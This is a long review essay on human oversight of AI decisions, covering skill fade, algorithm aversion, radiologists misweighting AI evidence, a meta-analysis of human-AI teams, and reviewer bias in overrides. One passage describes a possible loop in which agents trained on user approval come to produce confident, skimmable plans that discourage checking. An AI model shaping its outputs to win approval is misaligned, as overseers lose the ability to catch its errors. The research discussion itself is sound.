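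Monitoring has a deeper difficulty too. The plant installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether those decisions are right, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than any person can follow, so the operator can say only whether a decision looks acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what qualifies them to approve it.

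Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. And an operator who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one.

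As automation improves, operators intervene less often and get less practice. They usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they are least prepared when the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Part of this argument applies poorly to office decisions. Unlike a pilot who has to land an aircraft, the lender's employee can reject a proposal, leave the account alone and think about it the next day. But the argument about lost knowledge does apply. Someone who assessed loans by hand for ten years can recognise a strange proposal because she remembers what ordinary borrowers do. A successor who has only ever approved the AI's proposals has no such memory. Bainbridge saw the same risk in plants whose first monitors were former manual operators, because the system relied on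 skills that the next generation would not have.

### Whether AI agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can read them, and the user has a reason to let it continue because they want to get a job done. As the agent does more, the user gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and working through problems, which are the skills they would need to notice that the agent had gone wrong. Beginners may never acquire these skills.

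Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop, which they infer from how developers use approval and have not measured in a deployed agent. Developers often train and assess AI systems using people's approval. If a tired user approves an agent's plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer treats this approval as a sign of success, training will favour plans that are confident and easy to skim, even if no one intends this. Users will then find even less reason to stop and check.

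Their evidence for the claim about skill is uneven. They cite research on loss of skill under automation, reports from software developers who feel distant from the code they must review, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Measuring brain connectivity during essay writing does not test whether someone can catch an agent's mistake. Self-reports are more relevant but weaker as evidence. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said "my coding skills are getting rusty", which may well be true, but nobody tested those skills. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same weakness across the field, where most work either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual.

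A more direct measurement comes from the study mentioned earlier of clinicians who became worse at finding tumours without AI. Its before-and-after comparison can't easily separate lost skill from other changes over the same months, such as different patients or a heavier workload. It also measures how well clinicians work alone rather than how well they review the AI's work. A clinician who finds fewer tumours unaided may still be able to tell when the AI has marked the wrong spot. To test review, researchers would need to plant such mistakes before and after a long period of AI use.

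One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to form good habits. The first reply is stronger. People do adapt to agents, as the Claude Code figures show, but mostly by approving faster or turning off the approval requests.

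Practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi likewise propose regular work without AI, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and better-designed approval requests. All of these take working time, which the organisation usually bought the AI to save.

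They also recommend planting errors, as in the reliance drills described earlier. In the worked example, two planted errors an hour would raise the share of faulty proposals from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The employee would then have more errors to find and could learn immediately when she missed a planted one. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer can reduce this loss of trust by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and revealing each one after the decision, but reviewers who expect planted errors may start rejecting good proposals too.

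## Overruling correct advice

Even a rested and attentive reviewer can make an AI's decisions worse by rejecting correct advice. When the AI is very accurate, overruling a small share of its correct answers is enough to do more harm than the reviewer's corrections do good, as the formula in the opening section shows. Some reviewers overrule correct advice because they distrust algorithms. Others think well of the AI but combine its estimate badly with their own.

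### Aversion and justified scepticism

As defined in the opening section, algorithm aversion occurs only when the algorithm is the better judge. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human decision-maker in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Doctors who are wary of a newly bought AI may show a softer form, and their wariness may be justified if nobody has tested the AI on their patients.

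A reviewer can also reasonably reject advice from an AI with a proven record if she has good evidence that the advice is wrong. Suppose the lender's agent is right about nine freezes in ten, and the employee finds a note on the file about a failure in the bank's payment system. Such notes appear on 60% of the files where a freeze would be wrong and 2% of the files where it would be right. Out of 1,000 proposed freezes, 60 wrongful ones and 18 justified ones would have a note. A freeze with a note is therefore wrong about 77% of the time, and she should reject it.

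Now suppose she has only a feeling that the borrower is honest, and she gets this feeling about 40% of the wrongful freezes and 20% of the justified ones. If she overrode the agent whenever she had it, she would reject 40 wrongful freezes and 180 justified ones, even though the feeling is twice as common when the agent is wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, evidence justifies overriding a 90% accurate AI only when it is more than nine times as common among the AI's wrong answers as among its right ones.

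An employee who overrules an algorithm because of a feeling may be overrating her own impression rather than showing an aversion to algorithms. She might overrule a colleague just as readily. To show aversion to algorithms, researchers have to establish that the algorithm was better, that people had the chance to learn this, and that they judged it more harshly than they would have judged a person.

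### After people see an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

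The researchers divided people into four groups. One group saw how the model's predictions turned out for 15 applicants, another made its own predictions and saw how those turned out, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

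People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen their own. Across the five experiments, the model outperformed 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of results. Even the people it outperformed chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison. Seeing a human forecaster's mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

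The business-school model was not very good. It missed by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for people, and someone who answered "50th percentile" every time would have missed by about 25 if the ranks were evenly spread. People who watched only the model therefore had some reason to lose confidence in it, and doing so was not in itself a bias. The people who saw both the model's results and the human ones are a better test of bias, because they could compare the two.

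The effect also appeared with a much better model. In two experiments with 410 and 1,036 people, the task was to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how much confidence they had in each forecaster. Those who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most chose the human. People also tended to believe that algorithms weigh information more consistently, while humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone who believes this may expect a person to learn from an error but a model to keep making it.

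### The effect of a little control

In these experiments, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none of them. A reviewer with final authority can decide case by case, and this freedom makes people more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts with their own.

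The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts made little difference to whether they chose it, as long as they had some. In a later experiment with 816 people, 71% chose the model when they could move its forecasts by up to five or ten percentiles, and 68% when the limit was two, compared with 47% when they could not change them. People with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

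People may override good systems because they want to contribute something. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists this among several proposed reasons, and argues that a person who is legally or ethically responsible for a decision feels uncomfortable just approving it. The forecasters' small adjustments are consistent with this explanation, but also with a belief that the model was nearly right.

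People with some control made better forecasts mainly because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved its forecasts. In an experiment with 1,040 people and the airline task, those who could replace ten forecasts chose the model as often as those who could make only small adjustments. But they made larger changes and ended up no more accurate than people who had no control.

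A tight limit on adjustments suits an organisation that wants its staff to use a good forecasting model, but it is a poor safeguard because it stops reviewers from correcting large errors as well as from spoiling right answers. If a typing error leads a model to predict the 5th percentile for an excellent student, a reviewer who can add only two points can't fix it. Many decisions don't allow small adjustments anyway. For example, a lender either freezes an account or leaves it open.

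### Algorithm appreciation

In contrast to findings of algorithm aversion, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person.

The two findings may be compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see mistakes. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Massey and Simmons say their own results follow this pattern, with people usually content to choose the algorithm when they first hear of it but turning against it after a practice round. In the 2015 experiments too, people who had not yet seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster.

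Whose judgement the algorithm competes with also matters. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from another person, whereas most of the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues compared the algorithm with the participant's own forecast. When Dietvorst and colleagues compared it with a different participant's forecast instead, people were more willing to bet on the model, although this difference is between separate experiments. A reviewer might therefore trust an AI more than a colleague but less than themselves.

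How readily people accept a computer's advice also depends on the subject. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's.

If seeing mistakes reduces trust, feedback can do harm as well as good. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, feedback and payment together made people reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers. They could check each answer by working through the question, so becoming more suspicious could help them find errors. In the forecasting experiments, feedback led people to abandon the model for their own less accurate predictions, because they became more suspicious of it but had no way to tell which of its next predictions would be wrong.

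### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can also overrule correct advice without disliking algorithms. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave the probability of each disease sign but did not use clinical histories.

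Some radiologists read the same patient's X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, which let the researchers compare a radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without the AI. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

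The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when it was confident that a sign was absent, and made them less accurate when it was unsure. Radiologists who correctly combined the predictions with their own judgment would not, on average, do worse with the predictions than without them, because they could always ignore them. These radiologists must therefore have been combining the two badly.

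Agarwal and colleagues describe how they did so with a formula about odds. If a radiologist thinks a sign has a probability of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. In simplified form, the radiologist's final estimate is:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the sign were present than if it were absent. Someone who combines the sources correctly gives each a weight of 1, provided that the strength of the AI's evidence leaves out whatever the radiologist has already taken into account. In the version that best fitted the data, the weight on the radiologists' own judgement (d) was 0.88 and the weight on the AI's evidence (b) was 0.26, so they gave their own judgement nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that would be correct if it were entirely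 new to them.

The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as if it were entirely new, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI, which has analyzed only the same shadow, also gives 31%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 31%. If she counts the shadow again as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by another four and arrives at 16 to 9, or 64%.

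With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence, she would reach only about 39%. Giving the AI too little weight therefore limits the damage from double-counting. Underweighting alone could not have made the radiologists' estimates worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough. Double-counting can move them in the wrong direction. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas Agarwal and colleagues calculate that someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

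Both mistakes can lead a radiologist to overrule a sound judgement. She may order a follow-up even when the AI is almost certain that an X-ray is clear, because she gives its assessment too little weight. When the AI is unsure, double-counting may lead her to report a problem she would have dismissed if she had read the X-ray alone.

This finding and the mammography experiment described earlier, in which radiologists often gave a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion, can both be true, because a radiologist can move too far towards the AI when it is wrong and not far enough when it is right. The experiments also presented the advice differently. The mammography readers saw a single suggested rating after ten correct examples, while the chest radiologists saw probabilities.

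People in other jobs may underuse an AI for a different reason. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. The radiologists judged their own evidence about right but undervalued the AI's. Radiologists might therefore benefit more from seeing the AI's track record, and fact-checkers from seeing their own.

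Moehring also suggests training AI systems to look for evidence that people miss, even if this makes the AI less accurate on its own. People who treat the AI's evidence as separate from their own would then be less mistaken.

The radiology result relies on the panel's judgement, which may differ from the patient's true condition, though the findings held when the researchers used only cases on which the panel was clear. The average also combines very different results, since 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. Agarwal and colleagues add that their conclusions may not apply to generative AI, which can write explanations and answer questions as well as give a probability.

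### What the reviewer knows and the AI does not

The radiologists did have information that the AI's predictions missed. Among X-rays for which the AI gave similar predictions, their unaided estimates were higher when the panel had found a disease sign than when it had not. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its judgement and theirs would have been more accurate than 86%. A reviewer could easily lose this modest gain by combining the evidence badly.

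Workplace evidence is mixed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overruled the results of a hiring test more often tended to make worse hires. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare staff using a tool that scored the risk to a child were less likely to follow a score when it was faulty.

Extra knowledge helps people overrule a tool well only if it lets them separate the tool's wrong answers from its right ones. The child-welfare staff probably knew something that the tool did not, but a manager who has met a candidate also knows things that a test does not. The manager's liking for a candidate may be like the loan employee's feeling about an honest borrower, which was real information but too weak to justify overruling a good test. A social worker who knows that a family has a long record of reported harm, and sees a very low score, has evidence closer to the note about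 the payment failure.

Reviewers are probably more useful against malfunctions than against the ordinary errors of a good model. A tool that has lost part of its data can produce a score that plainly contradicts the file. Even when the tool works properly, it makes some mistakes because nobody can predict perfectly how a new employee will turn out, and nothing in the file helps reviewers spot them.

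Workplace evidence on overrides is incomplete in a way that laboratory experiments can avoid, because employers see how the people they hired performed but not how rejected candidates would have done. A manager may remember a brilliant hire whom the test had marked down, but can't know whether a rejected candidate would have been better. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill.

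### The average over 106 experiments

People and AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reviews how often this happens. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 results among them.

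Vaccaro and colleagues measured each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A negative g means that people with AI did worse than the comparison.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
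| The better one, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better one, in tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better one, where people were stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, where the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. A hospital that compares doctors who use AI with doctors who don't would see an improvement, and might never learn that the AI alone would have done better still. The first row may be somewhat too favourable, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish experiments more readily when people do better with AI than alone. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

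The finding for creative tasks is less certain than the one for decisions. It rests on only 34 results, and its interval includes zero, so there may be no effect. However, the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need inspiration with routine ones, so people and AI can each do the parts that suit them. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and then a person made it again.

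The largest difference is between tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and tasks where the AI outperformed them. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred bird images.

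Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. When people replace some of the AI's answers with their own, the combined accuracy moves towards theirs, so it falls if they are less accurate than the AI. But this can't explain the bird task, where people and the AI together did better than either alone.

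These averages cover very different experiments, and nearly 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. An organisation therefore can't use the average of −0.23 to predict what would happen in its own office. The review also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone. Most of its experiments used the researchers' own tasks and platforms, and many scored only overall accuracy, which gives no extra weight to rare mistakes that do enormous harm. An experiment that gives people and the AI identical information also removes the advantage that the child-welfare staff may have had.

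The search ended in June 2023, so the review doesn't directly cover the models that organisations use now. If AI has overtaken people at more tasks since then, more decisions will resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. In the used-car experiment with GPT-5.1, described in the opening section, people who used the AI's advice also did worse than the AI alone. But current models can answer a reviewer's questions and explain where they are unsure. Few of the older systems could do this, so the pooled average can't show how much it helps.

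### Dividing the cases instead

If people combine an AI's advice badly with their own judgement, an organisation could stop asking them to combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign X-rays when checking for one sign of disease, cloudy areas in the lung. Depending on the AI's prediction for each X-ray, the AI could decide, a radiologist could decide without seeing the prediction, or a radiologist could decide with it.

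The best arrangement seldom showed radiologists the AI's prediction, because the AI did better alone when it was confident and radiologists did better alone when it was unsure. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the prediction. If missing a case cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If missing a case was costly enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's help. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI, so training could change which arrangement is best.

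Few researchers have tried such a division with real people. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps or hurts.

Dividing the cases also leaves no person with final authority over those the AI decides alone. This may be acceptable for X-rays that are almost certainly clear. But if the lender let its agent freeze accounts whenever the agent was confident, no employee could reject a mistaken freeze, even if the note about the payment failure was already on the file.

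## How a reviewer's prejudice enters through the override

Reviewers can also follow an AI's advice about some people and overrule the same advice about others. In selective adherence, a reviewer follows advice that fits their prior beliefs or stereotypes and discounts advice that does not. For example, a lender's employee who thinks young men are careless with money might accept the freeze of a young man's account at once, but look for a reason to spare a retired teacher with the same score. She may believe that she judges every borrower on the facts. Her bias does not require a general distrust of algorithms, as in algorithm aversion, or any personal gain, as in corruption.

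### Equal scores, unequal outcomes

Suppose the employee reviews every account, including those the agent proposes to leave open. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 accounts. In each group, the agent proposes 200 freezes, 50 of them wrongful, and proposes to leave open 50 accounts that the lender should freeze.

The employee gives group A the benefit of the doubt and cancels 40 of the freezes on its accounts. She is suspicious of group B and freezes 40 of its accounts that the agent would have left open. In both groups, half of her overrides correct a mistake and the other half create one.

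| Per 1,000 accounts | Agent alone, either group | Group A after review | Group B after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts frozen | 200 | 160 | 240 |
| Wrongful freezes | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Risky accounts left open | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 900 | 900 |

After the employee's review, group B has 50% more frozen accounts than group A and more than twice as many wrongful freezes. Yet the final decisions are 90% accurate in both groups, the same as the agent alone, and she overrides 4% of proposals in both. A manager who looked only at these percentages would conclude that her review makes no difference, because accuracy counts a wrongful freeze and a missed risk as one error each. Her overrides replace wrongful freezes with missed risks in group A and do the reverse in group B.

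A reviewer could create a gap between two groups without ever freezing an account that the agent would have left alone. Suppose the agent proposed 200 freezes in each group. If she cancelled 40 in group A and none in group B, 160 accounts in A and 200 in B would be frozen. Each cancellation would look kind, and nobody in group B could point to a decision where she overruled the agent.

A difference in overrides between groups does not prove prejudice, however. If a bank that mostly serves group A has had a payment failure, the employee should cancel more freezes in group A. Researchers can separate prejudice from relevant knowledge by giving people the same case and changing only which group the person in it seems to belong to.

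### The same advice about different people

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, so the experiments gave no evidence of automation bias.

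In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both the expert's and the algorithm's advice, with no significant difference between them. Selective adherence therefore seems to occur with advice in general, whether or not it comes from an algorithm, and the algorithm's supposed neutrality did not prevent it.

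A third experiment repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. It again found no sign of automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused parents of fraud. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public. The civil servants may also have tried harder to appear fair because researchers were watching.

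In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where or how to direct police work. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Relying on intuition in this way would help an officer reject a faulty recommendation when the intuition is sound, but it would also lead a prejudiced officer to reject a fair one.

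Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found racial bias in how people used risk scores. They asked people recruited online to read descriptions of criminal defendants, including the defendant's race, and to estimate how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a computer's estimate. Seeing it raised their own estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. Even with the computer's estimate, participants predicted less accurately than the computer alone.

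A later experiment by Green and Chen (2021) shows that a score can widen a racial gap even if people respond to it in the same way for everyone. Participants now had to decide whether to release each defendant, weighing risk against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Seeing a score made them more sensitive to risk, which slightly increased the racial disparity in detention. If one group has higher estimated risks on average, anything that makes decision-makers care more about risk will harm that group more, so this gap would remain even if reviewers were trained out of every stereotype.

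The participants in both experiments were lay people with no defendant in front of them. Judges have legal training and must answer for their decisions, so court records are better evidence of how judges use scores.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that racial disparities in bail grew after the change. Judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

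Albright also found that judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new default more often. This can widen a state's racial gap even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. Suppose a state has two counties, and judges release 80% of moderate-risk defendants in the first and 60% in the second, regardless of race. If 80% of the state's white defendants appear in the first county and 80% of its Black defendants appear in the second, the state releases 76% of white defendants and 64% of Black defendants. Teaching judges to avoid stereotypes would not close this 12-percentage-point gap, because it comes from differences between courts.

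In court records, unlike in experiments, two defendants with the same score may differ in ways that the judge saw and the researcher did not. Albright's comparison of similar defendants reduces this problem but can't remove it.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac, examines how Virginia judges used risk scores in sentencing people for felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they regularly showed leniency to young defendants with high scores. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the judges were disregarding much of the score's predictive information. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Racial disparities did not shrink, and they grew in the courts that appeared to use the scores most.

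The leniency towards young people was uneven but not obviously prejudice. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A score that predicts reoffending does not measure blame, so the judges may have agreed with every prediction and still thought the recommended sentence wrong.

### Harsh marks from a machine

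A reviewer's corrections may also depend on whether the AI has been too harsh or too generous. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise that had already been marked 5 out of 10, and was told that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version, with four right answers, and 2 in the lenient version, with one. Teachers then gave their own mark.

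Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0. Despite its name, the measure does not compare groups of students.

| Average gap, in marks out of 10 | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.386 | 1.586 |
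| Mark too lenient | 1.942 | 1.818 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The remaining error was 0.2 marks larger on average, or 14% more than the 1.386 marks left when they thought a colleague had given the mark. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.302 marks, which is 22% of 1.386 and the figure in the paper's abstract. The 22% is an increase in the size of the remaining error, not in the number of errors teachers missed, and it isn't the share of marks that students lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 marks, or roughly 8% to 36%.

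The AI label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient, although that estimate is imprecise. The contrast between harsh and lenient marks was statistically significant. The difference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the intervals for some of these groups overlap those for other teachers.

It is less clear why the label mattered. Megalokonomou gives one explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as able and responsible. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so their marks may have influenced the ratings.

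The experiment did not vary the student's sex, ethnicity or background, so it did not directly test for prejudice. But it suggests that if a school's AI marks one group too harshly, teachers might correct less of that unfairness than if a colleague had been equally harsh. The Dutch experiments found no such difference between an algorithm's advice and a person's, so the effect may depend on the task. Real exercises also lack a checklist of right answers, which could make teachers rely more on either the AI or their own judgement.

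### Whether a person corrects a biased AI

The strongest test of whether a reviewer will remove an AI's bias comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) describes the test, and the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, followed in 2025.

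The applicants were 528 Italians and Germans who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair. Those in human resources were paid according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, and those in banking according to how much one of theirs had repaid.

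About a third of the professionals chose without an AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used neither characteristic. The researchers told both groups which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

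The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without an AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and Germans. Human review did not cancel the AI's bias, even though the professionals knew about it.

Copying the AI does not explain this, because participants chose the applicant it graded clearly better only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. A reviewer can lose most of the benefit of an AI's accuracy and still adopt some of its prejudice.

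The professionals had also said beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, with the generic AI and with no AI. The reviewers' own bias seems to have stayed the same strength, with the AI's bias added to it. This is a milder effect than the feared one, in which prejudiced reviewers use an AI's grades to discriminate more precisely. It also means the net result depends on the direction of each bias. An AI that favours men can offset a reviewer's preference for women or add to a preference for men.

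The professionals' pay depended on the applicants' performance and not on fairness, which made the more accurate generic AI harder to resist. Real employers often create the same incentive. Including gender and nationality made the generic AI more accurate on the study's data (about 91% to 92%, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI), although the researchers did not check this on a separate set of people. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw it as their role to represent their company and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override an AI.

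An AI may even give reviewers a bias they did not have before. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted pictures of light and dark cells with help from an AI that was systematically wrong about one mixture. People without the AI found the task easy, but those with it made many more errors on that mixture and tended to repeat them after the AI was gone. Judging cells differs from judging people, about whom reviewers may already hold stereotypes. But if reviewers can learn an AI's mistakes about borrowers in the same way, their employer can't fix the problem just by replacing the AI.

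### When reviewers make an AI's decisions fairer

Some reviewers correct unfair advice. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions by workers who choose which reports about children to investigate. The workers investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children, but the gap was smaller than it would have been if the agency had only followed its algorithm. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm could not take into account.

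The comparison relies on a hypothetical agency that obeys every score, and a smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers made the right decision about each child. The comparison does show that human discretion can reduce an algorithm's disparity as well as add to it. These workers had an advantage over the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment because they had information about each family beyond the score and had used the algorithm long enough to learn some of its weaknesses. The professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant as the AI did and got no feedback on how their choices had turned out.

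Knowing that an AI may be biased can help, but the evidence is mixed. The Dutch civil servants who had lived through a national scandal did not show selective adherence, while the hiring and lending professionals were swayed by an AI they knew was discriminatory. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a task like the one with the cells. In one of its experiments, 93% of people who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. But people could spot the AI's errors in that task by looking closely at a single sample, whereas an employee can't tell from one loan file that the agent is harsher on women.

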